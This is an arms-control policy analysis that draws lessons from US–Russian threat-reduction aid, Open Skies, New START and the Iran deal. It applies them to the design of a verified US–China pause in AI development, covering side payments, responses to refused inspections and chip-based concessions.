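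The United States weakened its bargaining position by agreeing to help build the store in 1993 but not starting to negotiate its inspection rights until October 1997. GAO had suggested in 1996 that Congress hold back construction money until the two sides agreed on inspections, and Congress did so with the 1998 funds. By February 1999 the Pentagon had committed about $165 million, while the negotiators had only a partial draft.

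The first building was ready in December 2003 and received its first material in July 2006. NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) puts the amount there at 25 tonnes, describes the material as pits (the plutonium cores of warheads) and notes that Russia has promised not to use it in weapons. If Russia reshaped the pieces before they arrived, as its negotiators said it would, their shape no longer shows where they came from.

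### Paying for a plant or for a result

The United States also spent almost $100 million on a plant at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, to turn liquid fuel from dismantled missiles into industrial chemicals. In 2002, when the plant was nearly ready, Russian officials disclosed that they had used the fuel for commercial space launches, and the plant never processed any. The Americans had the right to audit the plant, but this did not show them what was happening to fuel stored elsewhere.

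The fuel was at least no longer available for missiles, so the spending did not make the United States less safe. But the Pentagon had paid for a building that would be useful only if Russia did not sell or use the fuel first. The Pentagon could have asked to inspect the fuel tanks regularly, or made each stage of construction depend on Russia setting aside an agreed quantity of fuel.

A later arrangement in Ukraine tied payment to the result. The United States and Ukraine could not agree on how to dispose of solid-fuel motors from SS-24 missiles. Ukraine then paid for its own plant to wash out the fuel, while the United States paid to store 160 motors safely and agreed to buy the empty casings. It was easy to check that a casing was empty, and Ukraine received no purchase payment for a motor that still contained fuel.

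### Warhead sites and laboratories

Congress began funding better security at Russian warhead storage sites in 1995. For years Russia would not say exactly how many sites needed work or let Americans visit them to plan it. The Pentagon supplied fences as a quick fix. In February 2003 the two governments agreed on limited access, and in 2005 Presidents Bush and Putin promised to speed up the work. Russia then identified all the sites that needed improvements. The United States agreed to help at 15 of them and finished by the end of 2008.

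By 2009 the Energy Department had worked with the Russian navy and missile forces to improve security at 39 naval warhead sites and 25 missile-force sites. The naval sites and 11 stores of naval fuel together held about 4,000 warheads and 60 tonnes of material that could be used in weapons. GAO later reported that the two departments had spent over $2.2 billion on security improvements and related help in Russia by the end of fiscal year 2006.

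Russia never gave the Americans access to all its weapons sites. The Americans gave no help at bases where warheads were in operational use. Russia kept them out of many plants in its nuclear weapons complex and withheld information about its biological weapons facilities. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, testimony to Congress in March 2003, described such refusals as a persistent problem across the American programmes, along with Russia's failure to pay its share.

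Russia was most willing to admit Americans to sites where they would learn least. The United States already knew a good deal about missile silos and bombers, which START required Russia to declare and open to inspection. Americans could have learned more from access to warhead designs or the history of a biological laboratory, and Russia was less willing to grant it. Access to warhead storage sites improved after 2003, but those visits concerned fences, alarms and guards, and did not require the Americans to see inside a weapon.

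### Buying the uranium

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads over 20 years. Russia diluted the uranium into fuel for nuclear power stations before shipping it. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), the United States received 1,487 tonnes of this fuel from 1995 to 1998. A tonne of weapons uranium makes about 30 tonnes of reactor fuel, so these deliveries came from roughly 50 tonnes of weapons uranium, a tenth of the total. Russia completed the sale in December 2013.

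The purchase differed from the aid programmes because Russia was selling something valuable. Russia earned money by destroying weapons material, and the United States received fuel it could use. If either side had stopped, the other would have kept what it had already received, and no building would have been left half-finished.

The buyer could weigh and test the fuel when it arrived, but this could not prove that the uranium had come from warheads rather than an old stockpile. The two governments therefore negotiated additional access and monitoring. The material's origin mattered less here than at Mayak, because each delivery left Russia with less material for making new warheads even if some of the uranium had never been in one.

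This arrangement suits a limit on something the buyer wants and the seller can run out of. It would not work for a promise not to train an AI model, because the seller would have nothing to deliver. A buyer also could not safely pay for a model's weights on condition that the seller delete them, because the seller could keep a copy.

### Why Russia let the agreement lapse

Russia signed the umbrella agreement with the United States in 1992, when it was short of money. In 2012 the United States proposed extending it on mostly the same terms. By October Russian officials were saying they would let it lapse, and it expired on 17 June 2013.

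Russia could now pay for much of the work itself. It would also no longer admit American contractors to sensitive military sites, even if refusing meant losing the aid. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, Russian officials called the old terms unfair because Americans had extensive access to Russian facilities and forces while Russians had no similar access in the United States. Some American analysts thought this objection reasonable, but Pentagon contracting rules limited how far the United States could relax its demands.

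Both complaints had existed in the 1990s, but Russia had needed the money more. The aid bought access only as long as Russia valued the aid above its privacy. Inspections under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, continued after the aid agreement ended. Those inspections were reciprocal, and Russia would have lost its own right to inspect American bases if it had stopped them.

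The two governments signed a narrower arrangement three days before the old one expired. Russia's defence ministry took no part, so joint work on missiles and warhead security ended. The Energy Department expected to keep working with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, to protect nuclear material, but in late 2014, after seizing Crimea, Russia stopped accepting that help too. Congress then restricted the funding. In 2020 GAO reported that American law generally prohibited the Energy Department's nuclear security agency from paying for such work in Russia, and that Russia had set conditions for cooperation that Washington would not meet.

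### When a payment closes the gap

Gan's agreement game has no side payments, but its payoffs can show when they would help. In the game's example, a joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and a unit of monitoring costs each country 27. If a unit instead cost country A 10 and country B 60, perhaps because B has to shield many more military sites, deterring a breakout would still require 0.0319 findings a month.

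| | A | B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the pause | 1.500 | 1.500 | 3.000 |
| Cost of monitoring at the floor | 0.319 | 1.915 | 2.234 |
| What is left | 1.181 | −0.415 | 0.766 |

B refuses because it would be worse off than in a race. But the two countries' combined gain exceeds the cost of monitoring, so A can afford to compensate B. Any payment between 0.42 and 1.18 leaves both better off. A payment of 0.80 would split the benefit evenly, leaving each country 0.38 better off than in a race.

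The payment has to grow if the response window shrinks during the pause, as it does in Gan's main example. By month 6 the floor is 0.0374 and B needs at least 0.74, while A can still pay up to 1.13. At about month 10.8 the joint cost of monitoring reaches the joint gain of 3.0, and after that no payment can make the deal worthwhile for both sides. A payer that fixes the sum at the start may therefore be asked for more later, as the Pentagon was at Mayak, though the cause there was Russia's budget.

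The price of 60 can include B's lost secrets if B will put a price on them. Russia apparently did so at its warhead stores, but by 1999 the American offer had not persuaded it to show the shape of its plutonium pieces. If B thinks an inspection could make it lose a war, its price may be more than A would gain from the agreement.

### When the payment should stop

A cautious payer might want to pay 0.5 only while the agreement lasts and stop if inspectors find cheating. This also changes what the payer risks by its own cheating. The table gives A's payoffs before the cost of monitoring.

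| A's outcome | No payment | 0.5 that stops when inspectors catch either side | 0.5 paid up front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A cheats and escapes detection | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Inspectors catch A and both race | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Findings a month needed to deter A | 0.0319 | 0.0442 | 0.0319 |

With a payment that stops when cheating is found, A loses only 1.0 if inspectors catch it, instead of 1.5, because it no longer has to pay B. It still gains 0.7 if it escapes detection. The chance of catching A in time therefore has to rise from 32% to 41%, which raises the floor to

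ln((2.7 − 1.0)/(2.0 − 1.0)) / 12 = 0.0442 findings a month.

Gan's model applies the same rate of monitoring to both countries, so B has to accept the extra checks too. They would cost B 2.65, more than the 2.0 it gains from the pause and the payment together. The joint cost is 3.10, above the joint gain of 3.0, so the deal fails. A larger payment of the same kind would not help, because each increase raises B's monitoring costs by more than it adds to B's income.

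If A pays the 0.5 up front, it loses that amount whether or not it keeps the agreement, so the payment no longer affects its choice and the floor stays at 0.0319. After paying for monitoring, A ends up with 1.68 and B with about 1.09, so both prefer the agreement to a race.

If B is paid up front, it may then keep the inspectors out. B would avoid the 1.92 loss from monitoring and end up with 1.5, its payoff from the race plus the payment, which is more than the 1.09 it would get by carrying out the agreement. A larger payment would not remove the temptation, because B would keep the extra money either way.

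A can protect itself by paying only after B has admitted the inspectors and spent the necessary money. But A could then refuse to pay, and B, having already spent the money, would still do better by pausing than by racing. A third party trusted by both sides could hold the payment and release it as soon as the inspectors confirm that they have the agreed access. The release of Iran's frozen funds in instalments worked similarly, though the governments that had frozen the money still controlled it.

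The third party could also hold the money until the end of the pause, returning it to A if inspectors caught B cheating and paying it to B if they caught A. A would then have no extra reason to cheat. B would have more to lose, so the monitoring needed to deter it would fall to 0.025 findings a month, though deterring A would still take 0.0319. Someone would have to decide which side had cheated, and B would have to bear the burden of inspections long before it received any of the money.

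## Decide in advance what follows when access is refused

Inspectors cannot force a host to let them in. If the host refuses, the other government has to persuade it to change its mind or protect itself in some other way. It has four main choices.

| Answer | What it restores | What it cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in kind, by closing its own sites | equal exposure | whatever inspectors would have seen in the meantime |
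| Withhold the next step | protection against further loss | anything already delivered |
| Restore penalties automatically | the legal pressure that existed before the deal | money already released, and time |
| Leave | freedom to do what the agreement forbade | its own right to inspect, and sometimes its allies' |

None of these gets inspectors back in. In three agreements that broke down between 2015 and 2026, the host rarely changed its mind afterwards.

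### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty did not let members close any of their territory, but Russia restricted flights in three places. It limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and restricted access over Moscow. It also kept planes away from its border with the Georgian regions of South Ossetia and Abkhazia. Russia recognised the two regions as independent countries, so it said the treaty's ban on flights within ten kilometres of a border with a non-member applied to them. According to NTI's timeline, the US State Department formally found Russia in breach in June 2015.

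The United States responded in kind two years later, announcing limits on Russian flights over military sites in Alaska and Hawaii and no longer letting Russian crews stay overnight at two air bases. Russia then barred American planes from starting flights at three Russian bases. The Congressional Research Service reports that the two countries resolved some of the American complaints through the treaty's commission, but others remained.

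A 2018 dispute ended better. The United States delayed that year's flights by blocking approval of Russia's new digital cameras. It reversed the decision late in the year, and American flights over Russia resumed in February 2019. Only a single technical approval was in dispute, and both governments still wanted the flights.

In May 2020 the United States announced that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, citing Russian violations, and it left that November after the required six months' notice. Russia said in January 2021 that it would begin to withdraw, though its foreign minister suggested that it might reconsider if the United States came back. The United States declined to rejoin that May, and Russia left in December.

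When the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, allies without satellites lost more than it did. By 2019 it had made nearly three times as many flights over Russia as Russia had made over the United States, but it also had satellites, and in 2018 a House committee had blocked a plan to replace its two ageing observation planes. Russia then withdrew too. One reason given in its parliament's withdrawal bill was that the United States could still get pictures of Russia from its NATO allies, while Russia could no longer fly over the United States. The 32 remaining members can still fly over one another, but not over Russia.

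### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. In March 2020 the two governments agreed to suspend inspections because of the pandemic, and inspections never resumed. When Washington tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that Western sanctions made it harder for its own inspectors to travel. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He complained that the West was helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases while asking to inspect them.

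The United States again answered in kind. From March 2023 it withheld half-yearly figures on its nuclear forces, and by June it had also stopped notifying Russia of missile movements and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance, but Russia did not. The United States still stayed in the treaty, and both governments said they would respect the limit on warheads. The limit therefore lasted almost three years longer than Russia's participation in the checks, though neither side could confirm by inspection that the other was complying.

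The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two presidents had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In October the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) wrote that the two countries had no treaty limiting their arsenals, no tacit understanding and no talks on a new treaty. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidents remained in force.

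Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time. Washington was not interested, because it did not want to limit its arsenal while China was expanding its own. President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, but AP's *Nuclear Arms and Ending Wars in Iran and Ukraine Top the Agenda* notes that China has less reason to accept limits, since it has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each.

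The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), so nothing beyond that promise has yet replaced New START.

### The Iran deal

When the United States left the Iran deal in May 2018, the remaining governments could not offset the sanctions it restored. Iran waited a year, began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and in February 2021 ended the extra access the deal had given inspectors. Withholding its side of the bargain did not bring the United States back.

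The Western governments got more from Iran with the small threat of a critical resolution than by passing one. In September 2021 they dropped a planned resolution after Iran agreed to prolong some of the monitoring, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran* recounts. When they passed one in June 2022, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras.

The deal also contained an automatic penalty, known as snapback. Any government in the deal could complain to the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but here a veto could only stop the Council from keeping them lifted, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. The clause was not clear enough about who could use it. When the United States tried to trigger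 snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, most Council members said it had lost the right.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites and less than two months before the clause expired. Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning in September, but they could refuse to help enforce them. A year later they were still blocking the UN committee that oversees the sanctions, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026).

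Snapback did not reopen the bombed sites either. Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections, but Iran later declared the agreement void. Inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites by November 2025, according to the IAEA (2025). Then a new war began on 28 February 2026. In June the head of the IAEA said an interim agreement between the United States and Iran required access for his inspectors, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reports.

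By November 2026, Iran had kept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites for 17 months. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and the agency does not know what happened to it. Even if inspectors returned now, they would have to reconstruct where the uranium had been for a year and a half.

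The two sides also disagree about the order of steps. The agency has proposed gradual measures to bring inspectors back, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran wants practical steps to lift sanctions first, with inspections as part of a final agreement. Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, added that the agency could not demand access to the bombed sites until it condemned the attacks.

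Tehran also claims that its enemies could use the inspectors' information to plan new strikes, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz (2026). The claim would suit a government that wanted to hide its uranium, but Coe and Vaynman describe the same fear, and foreign aircraft have bombed sites that inspectors used to visit.

### How long the answers took

| Refusal | Answer | Months between them | Did access return? |
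|---|---|---|---|
| Russia restricts Open Skies flights (formal finding in June 2015) | the United States restricts Russian flights, 2017 | about 24 | partly |
| The United States blocks Russia's new cameras, 2018 | Washington reverses its own decision | less than 12 | yes |
| Russia refuses New START inspections, August 2022 | the United States withholds data, March 2023 | 7 | no |
| Iran ends extra monitoring, February 2021 | UN sanctions return, September 2025 | 55 | no |
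| Iran closes its bombed sites, June 2025 | the IAEA's board reports Iran to the Security Council, September 2026 | 15 | not by November 2026 |

Governments waited because they needed to establish the facts, win their allies' support and leave time for diplomacy. The last row also reflects an older dispute. In June 2025, just before the strikes, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Three times, the board put off reporting this to the Security Council, according to an ABP Live opinion article, *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026).

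The board was faster in the previous Iranian case, but the first UN sanctions still came 15 months after it found a breach. According to *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* (2026), by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, the board found the breach in September 2005 and reported it in February 2006, and the sanctions followed that December.

These delays support the National Institute for Public Policy's complaint that governments overlook violations to keep an agreement alive, but they don't prove that a faster response would have worked. Wars in Ukraine and Iran made both hosts more afraid of inspectors, and a prompt penalty would not have removed that fear. The Western governments also got slightly more monitoring in Iran in 2021 by holding back their rebuke.

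### Does reciprocity enforce itself?

New START's inspections outlasted American aid to Russia, which suggests that a reciprocal agreement needs no separate penalty for refusing access, because each host knows that its rival can close its own sites in return. But by 2023 Russia was willing to give up its access to American sites.

In a hypothetical agreement with 36 months left, the host loses secrets worth 3 units a month by being inspected and gains 4 units a month by inspecting its rival. If it refuses inspectors for the whole period, it saves 108 units. But if the rival responds by closing its own sites at once, the host loses 144, so it does better to keep the agreement.

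The result depends on how quickly the rival responds. If it takes seven months, as the United States did in 2022 and 2023, the host keeps its own inspections until then and loses 116, slightly more than it saves. At nine months the loss equals the saving. At 24 months the host loses only 48, much less than it saves.

A quick response to refusal also fails if the host becomes more afraid of inspection. If a war raises the harm the host expects from inspection from 3 to 5 a month, refusing spares it 180, more than the 144 it can lose. To keep the agreement, the rival then has to add a penalty of more than 36 or find a way for inspections to reveal less.

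A host that refuses access will at least believe a threat to close one's own sites in return, because a government that dislikes being inspected gives up little by carrying it out. But such a government may also welcome the excuse to close them. The United States, for example, had little need of Open Skies pictures. Withholding access punishes a rival only as much as the rival values that access, and Russia's choice in 2023 suggests that it valued inspections of American bases less than the privacy of its own.

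With AI, the value of access could also fall over time. A chip count goes out of date, so each side needs a new one every few months. But an inspector needs to learn only once how a rival trains its models. If the country that is behind gets most of what it wants from the first year of inspections, the threat to end them will deter it less in the second.

### What an AI agreement would need

The answers in the table took between seven and 55 months, not counting the American reversal. In Gan's example the response window is 12 months when the pause begins and 8.6 months a year later. Any delay in answering comes out of that time. If governments need *d* months to act after a finding, inspectors have only 12 − *d* months to make one, and the monitoring floor rises to

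0.383 / (12 − *d*),

where 0.383 is the logarithm from the earlier formula for the floor. A three-month delay raises the floor from 0.0319 to 0.043 findings a month. A seven-month delay raises it to 0.077, above the ceiling of 0.0556, so no deal is possible. The longest delay the example allows is 5.1 months at the start of the pause and 1.7 months a year later. These figures rest on Gan's illustrative payoffs, but under them even the fastest answer in the table would have been too slow.

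An agreement has to say when a refusal counts as a violation. Otherwise refusing inspectors would be the safest way to cheat, because they cannot find violations in a building they cannot enter. Hosts will sometimes have good reasons to refuse, such as a flood or an epidemic, but the pause in New START inspections lasted 29 months before Russia openly refused to end it. In an AI agreement, that would be longer than the time available to respond to a violation. A safer clause would end an emergency pause after, say, 30 days unless both governments renewed it, and would require the host to keep cameras and meters running during the pause.

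Delay also matters if one side is supplying chips in return for access. Suppose the United States sends China 10,000 H100s a month and China turns inspectors away. If Washington takes seven months to stop the shipments, China receives 70,000 more chips. Even one month's shipment could complete about ten training runs of 10^24 FLOP, the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, within a month. Stopping shipments limits the damage, but China could still train forbidden models on the chips it already has. Each shipment should therefore leave only after the latest inspection has taken place, so that a refusal stops the next shipment without a political decision.

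The other side's return to racing should not be automatic in the same way. Suppose there is a 5% chance every three months that a host turns inspectors away for an innocent reason, such as a power failure or a badly translated order. If each refusal ended the agreement, a 36-month pause would have a 46% chance of ending by accident. If the host instead had 30 days to let the inspectors in, and did so in nine out of ten innocent cases, the chance would fall to about 6%.

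Negotiators could combine these into a schedule. Shipments would stop on the day of the refusal, and the other country could close its own sites after two weeks. After 30 days without access or an alternative that both sides accepted, it could resume development. The 30-day grace period would use up a month of the response window. In Gan's example, losing that month ends cooperation about four months sooner, so the two countries would need to shorten the grace period as the pause went on.

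The same schedule could apply to a government that leaves openly. Open Skies required six months' notice of withdrawal and New START required three. Notice gives the other side time to prepare, as long as inspections continue until the last day. Russia avoided the notice period by suspending New START, a step the treaty did not provide for. An AI agreement could treat suspension as withdrawal without notice and let the other side resume development at once.

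No clause will stop a government from breaking off cooperation over something unrelated. China held nuclear arms control talks with the United States in November 2023, then declined to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. In an AI agreement, a similar dispute could keep inspectors out of Chinese data centres during a crisis, when Washington would be most worried about what was happening inside.

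## Choose what the United States and China could offer each other

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the risks of AI. They have not agreed to limit AI, and no public text from either government gives the other a right to inspect anything. Negotiators seeking a limit would have to start from what each government already wants from the other, and most of that has little to do with AI.

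### What the two governments have agreed so far

In May 2026, President Trump made the first visit to Beijing by an American president since 2017. He and President Xi Jinping agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They also set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, where officials now bargain over tariffs and investment.

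Chinese and US officials held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of trade consultations, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi was then in Washington on a state visit, and when it ended the two governments announced a separate AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. The American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and schedules the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue" and schedules it "in" November. Trump wants "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence" in ordinary use. The White House announced that both countries would use the new term, but China's foreign ministry said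 only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. Researchers usually reserve "super intelligence" for systems that far surpass people, so a treaty clause using the term could cover every chatbot under Trump's definition or no existing system under theirs.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports remarks that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made shortly before the two presidents met again. He said that the governments were setting up the incident channel and that he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination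 on AI safety and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but it mentions no session of the AI dialogue. If officials did meet, neither government appears to have published a result.

The nearest thing to a limit is an oral understanding about weapons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. Nobody has defined a "major" operation. Even with a definition, each side could check compliance only by inspecting the other's command systems, which both would be extremely reluctant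 to allow.

### What each side asks for and refuses

Xi wants the United States to loosen its export restrictions on advanced chips and permanently stop selling arms to Taiwan, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). At the White House, he told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI, "not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He probably meant export controls, but a Chinese official could use the same phrase to argue against inspections.

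On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips and on renting them remotely. Two Chinese ministries objected. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the United States needed to take concrete steps to undo the harm. Wu Xinbo, an international relations scholar at Fudan University, wanted officials to carry out what the presidents had already agreed. Neither scholar raised inspections, and neither did Xi in the Chinese accounts of the two meetings. Beijing has publicly asked for access to technology but has not said what access to its own laboratories it would give in return.

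American officials have their own reasons for refusing. Before the September talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. He has since said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. A government that thinks its lead protects it has little reason to accept a pause, however good the inspections are.

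Some in Washington disagree, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who has called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But she is one member of the House, and a pause that Congress imposed only on American companies would give Beijing a concession that US negotiators would want to trade.

Washington does ask China for other things. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a reprint of the White House's September summary, lists steadier supplies of rare earths and other critical minerals, controls on the chemicals used to make fentanyl, more refined petroleum and purchases of American coal. China could offer any of these in exchange for access to American sites or for chips.

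### Four tests of a concession

A good concession is something the other side wants that doesn't help it break the agreement. The giver must be able to take it back, and the officials negotiating the agreement must be able to deliver it. Few concessions meet all four conditions.

| Concession | Does the other side want it? | Does it make a breakout easier? | Can the giver withdraw it? | Who must approve it? |
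|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | China wants the best ones, and has ordered few of those on offer | yes | only chips not yet delivered | the US Commerce Department and the president |
| Rented computing time | probably, since China opposed the new curbs | yes, while the rental lasts | at once | the same, and the companies that own the chips |
| Use of American models over the internet | unclear | yes, if users train their own models on the answers | at once, but users keep what they learned | the companies and the Commerce Department |
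| Tariff cuts | yes, on both sides | barely | yes | both presidents, on their trade officials' advice |
| Critical minerals | the United States does | slightly, because chip makers use some of them | yes | China's Commerce Ministry |
| Joint safety research | both governments say so | depends on the subject | not once results are shared | both governments and the laboratories |
| Reciprocal visits | neither has asked | depends on what visitors see | only future visits | both governments, companies and perhaps Congress |

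### Chips

Washington already licenses the sale of some advanced chips to China. The best one it allows is Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. In an interview reported by Reuters (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), Bessent called it a second-tier chip and said there had been a "paucity of orders" for it because China was building its own industry, which he thought was many years behind. The report includes no shipment figure from him.

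Bessent had a reason to describe the controls as firm and China as uninterested, so his account warrants some caution, but it is consistent with what Xi has asked for. If Chinese companies rarely buy the H200, offering more of them would gain the United States little verification access. Washington is least willing to sell the chips that Beijing does want.

The officials who talk to China about AI also don't control this concession alone. Bessent runs the Treasury, but the Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, writes the chip rules. Bessent spoke publicly of differences between the two departments over chips, though he later played them down. Before admitting inspectors, a Chinese negotiator would want to know whether the Treasury's promise of chips would survive the next Commerce Department rule.

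The main weakness of offering chips is that Washington could stop future shipments but not recover earlier ones. If sales stopped after a year at 10,000 H200s a month, China would still have 120,000 chips, enough for about 124 training runs a month at Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 FLOP.

### Paying with the thing the agreement limits

Most proposals for benefit-sharing run into difficulty because the country that is behind most wants computing power, and limits on AI work by restricting it. China could use chips it received for pausing to train a forbidden model, whereas North Korea could not make a bomb from the fuel oil it received for freezing its reactors.

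In Gan's example, chip stocks double every six months, so purchases that kept the follower's stock at twice its normal size would do roughly the same damage as starting the pause six months late.

| Follower's stock of chips | Response window at the start (months) | Monitoring floor at the start (findings a month) | Month in which cooperation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| no purchases | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 18.9 |
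| 25% larger | 11.5 | 0.0334 | 17.0 |
| 50% larger | 11.0 | 0.0348 | 15.4 |
| twice as large | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 12.9 |
| four times as large | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 6.9 |

(The windows for 25% and 50% are interpolations.)

Chips would do less damage than the objection suggests. Even if the follower had twice the chips, its floor would start well below the ceiling of 0.0556, so a deal would still be possible, though it would last six months less. The effect is small because the follower in Gan's model at first relies mostly on learning from the leader. Chips would do more harm if Chinese laboratories depend more on their own research than that follower does.

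Future shipments also give the follower something to lose. Suppose the shipments still to come are worth 0.25 to it, a sixth of what it gains from the pause, and that they stop if inspectors catch it cheating. The floor at the start is then

ln((3.2 + 0.25 − 1.0)/(2.5 + 0.25 − 1.0)) / 10.3 = 0.0327,

almost the same as with no purchases at all. But this protection runs out as the shipments arrive. After the last one, the follower has all the chips and no further payment to lose, and the floor is back to what the larger stock requires. A seller would do better with a small shipment every month, continuing to the end of the agreement, than with a large one at the start.

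Supporters of benefit-sharing have three main replies to the difficulty: put locks on the chips, sell access to them rather than the chips themselves, or restrict them to civilian work.

#### Locked chips

A chip with one of the secure devices that Aarne and Petrie describe could block its own use in a large training run, or stop working unless both governments renewed its licence. If the devices could not be bypassed, the chips would be useless in a breakout and the response window would stay at 12 months.

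The governments could not rely on the lock just because it would probably hold. If there were a one in five chance that Chinese engineers could break it, the average chance of catching a breakout in time would fall only from 32% to 31%. But China would know whether it had broken the lock, the United States would not, and China would cheat if it had. Monitoring would therefore have to be strong enough for that case, at 0.0374 rather than 0.0319.

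China would also have to accept chips that the United States could disable. If the lock were a licence that both governments had to renew, Washington could shut down chips in Chinese hospitals and banks during a crisis over Taiwan. A lock that blocked only large training runs would be easier to accept, because the chips would keep working for other uses. Neither kind of lock is ready, and companies that order few ordinary H200s seem unlikely to buy restricted ones.

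#### Services instead of hardware

The United States could let Chinese companies rent chips in data centres outside China. This would be far easier to withdraw than a sale, because the United States could cut off access within minutes and China would be left with no extra chips. However, Washington has just made such rentals harder, since the November rules cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

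Renting has two problems of its own. The first is that a customer could do forbidden training on rented chips while the agreement was still in force. Scher and colleagues' draft would require approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP, an amount of computation that ten H100s can do in about 29 days. A hundred customers who each stayed just below that threshold would together have about enough computation for a run at the 10^24 cap. The data centre's owner would have to find out whether they were really one customer and whether their machines were exchanging data.

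The second problem is that renting chips could expose Chinese companies' secrets. A company that does this puts its code and data on machines that an American company or a US ally controls, and confidential computing is not yet reliable enough to protect them. Both governments might prefer a data centre in a third country, with inspectors from both sides, though they would still have to trust the host country.

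An alternative is to supply chips that can run models for users but cannot easily train them, such as Scher and Thiergart's groups of 128 chips with slow outside connections. Whether this is enough depends on the limit on training. One such group could do a 10^24 FLOP training run on its own in about seven and a half months, so under the strict draft treaty the groups would have to be much smaller or inspectors would have to watch them. A group of 16 chips would need about five years. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, the highest threshold among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, a group of 128 would need more than 600 years to reach it.

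Chips used to answer questions can also run AI agents that write code and test research ideas, and a follower could use those agents to speed up the research that a pause is meant to stop.

Selling access to finished models over the internet needs no chips in China, and it could be the benefit for which the United States gives up the least. But Chinese developers could train their own models on the answers. The provider could limit how much each customer asks, or offer only models that China's own laboratories have already matched, which would be safer but less valuable to China.

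#### Civilian uses

Scher and colleagues' draft limits its benefits to permitted uses, which might include medicine or education, but substitution weakens this limit. If the United States supplies 20,000 chips for Chinese hospitals, China can move 20,000 of its own chips from hospitals to something else, and inspectors auditing the hospitals would find nothing wrong. Members of Congress made the same complaint, about a less direct form of substitution, when the United States spent money on dismantling Russia's missiles.

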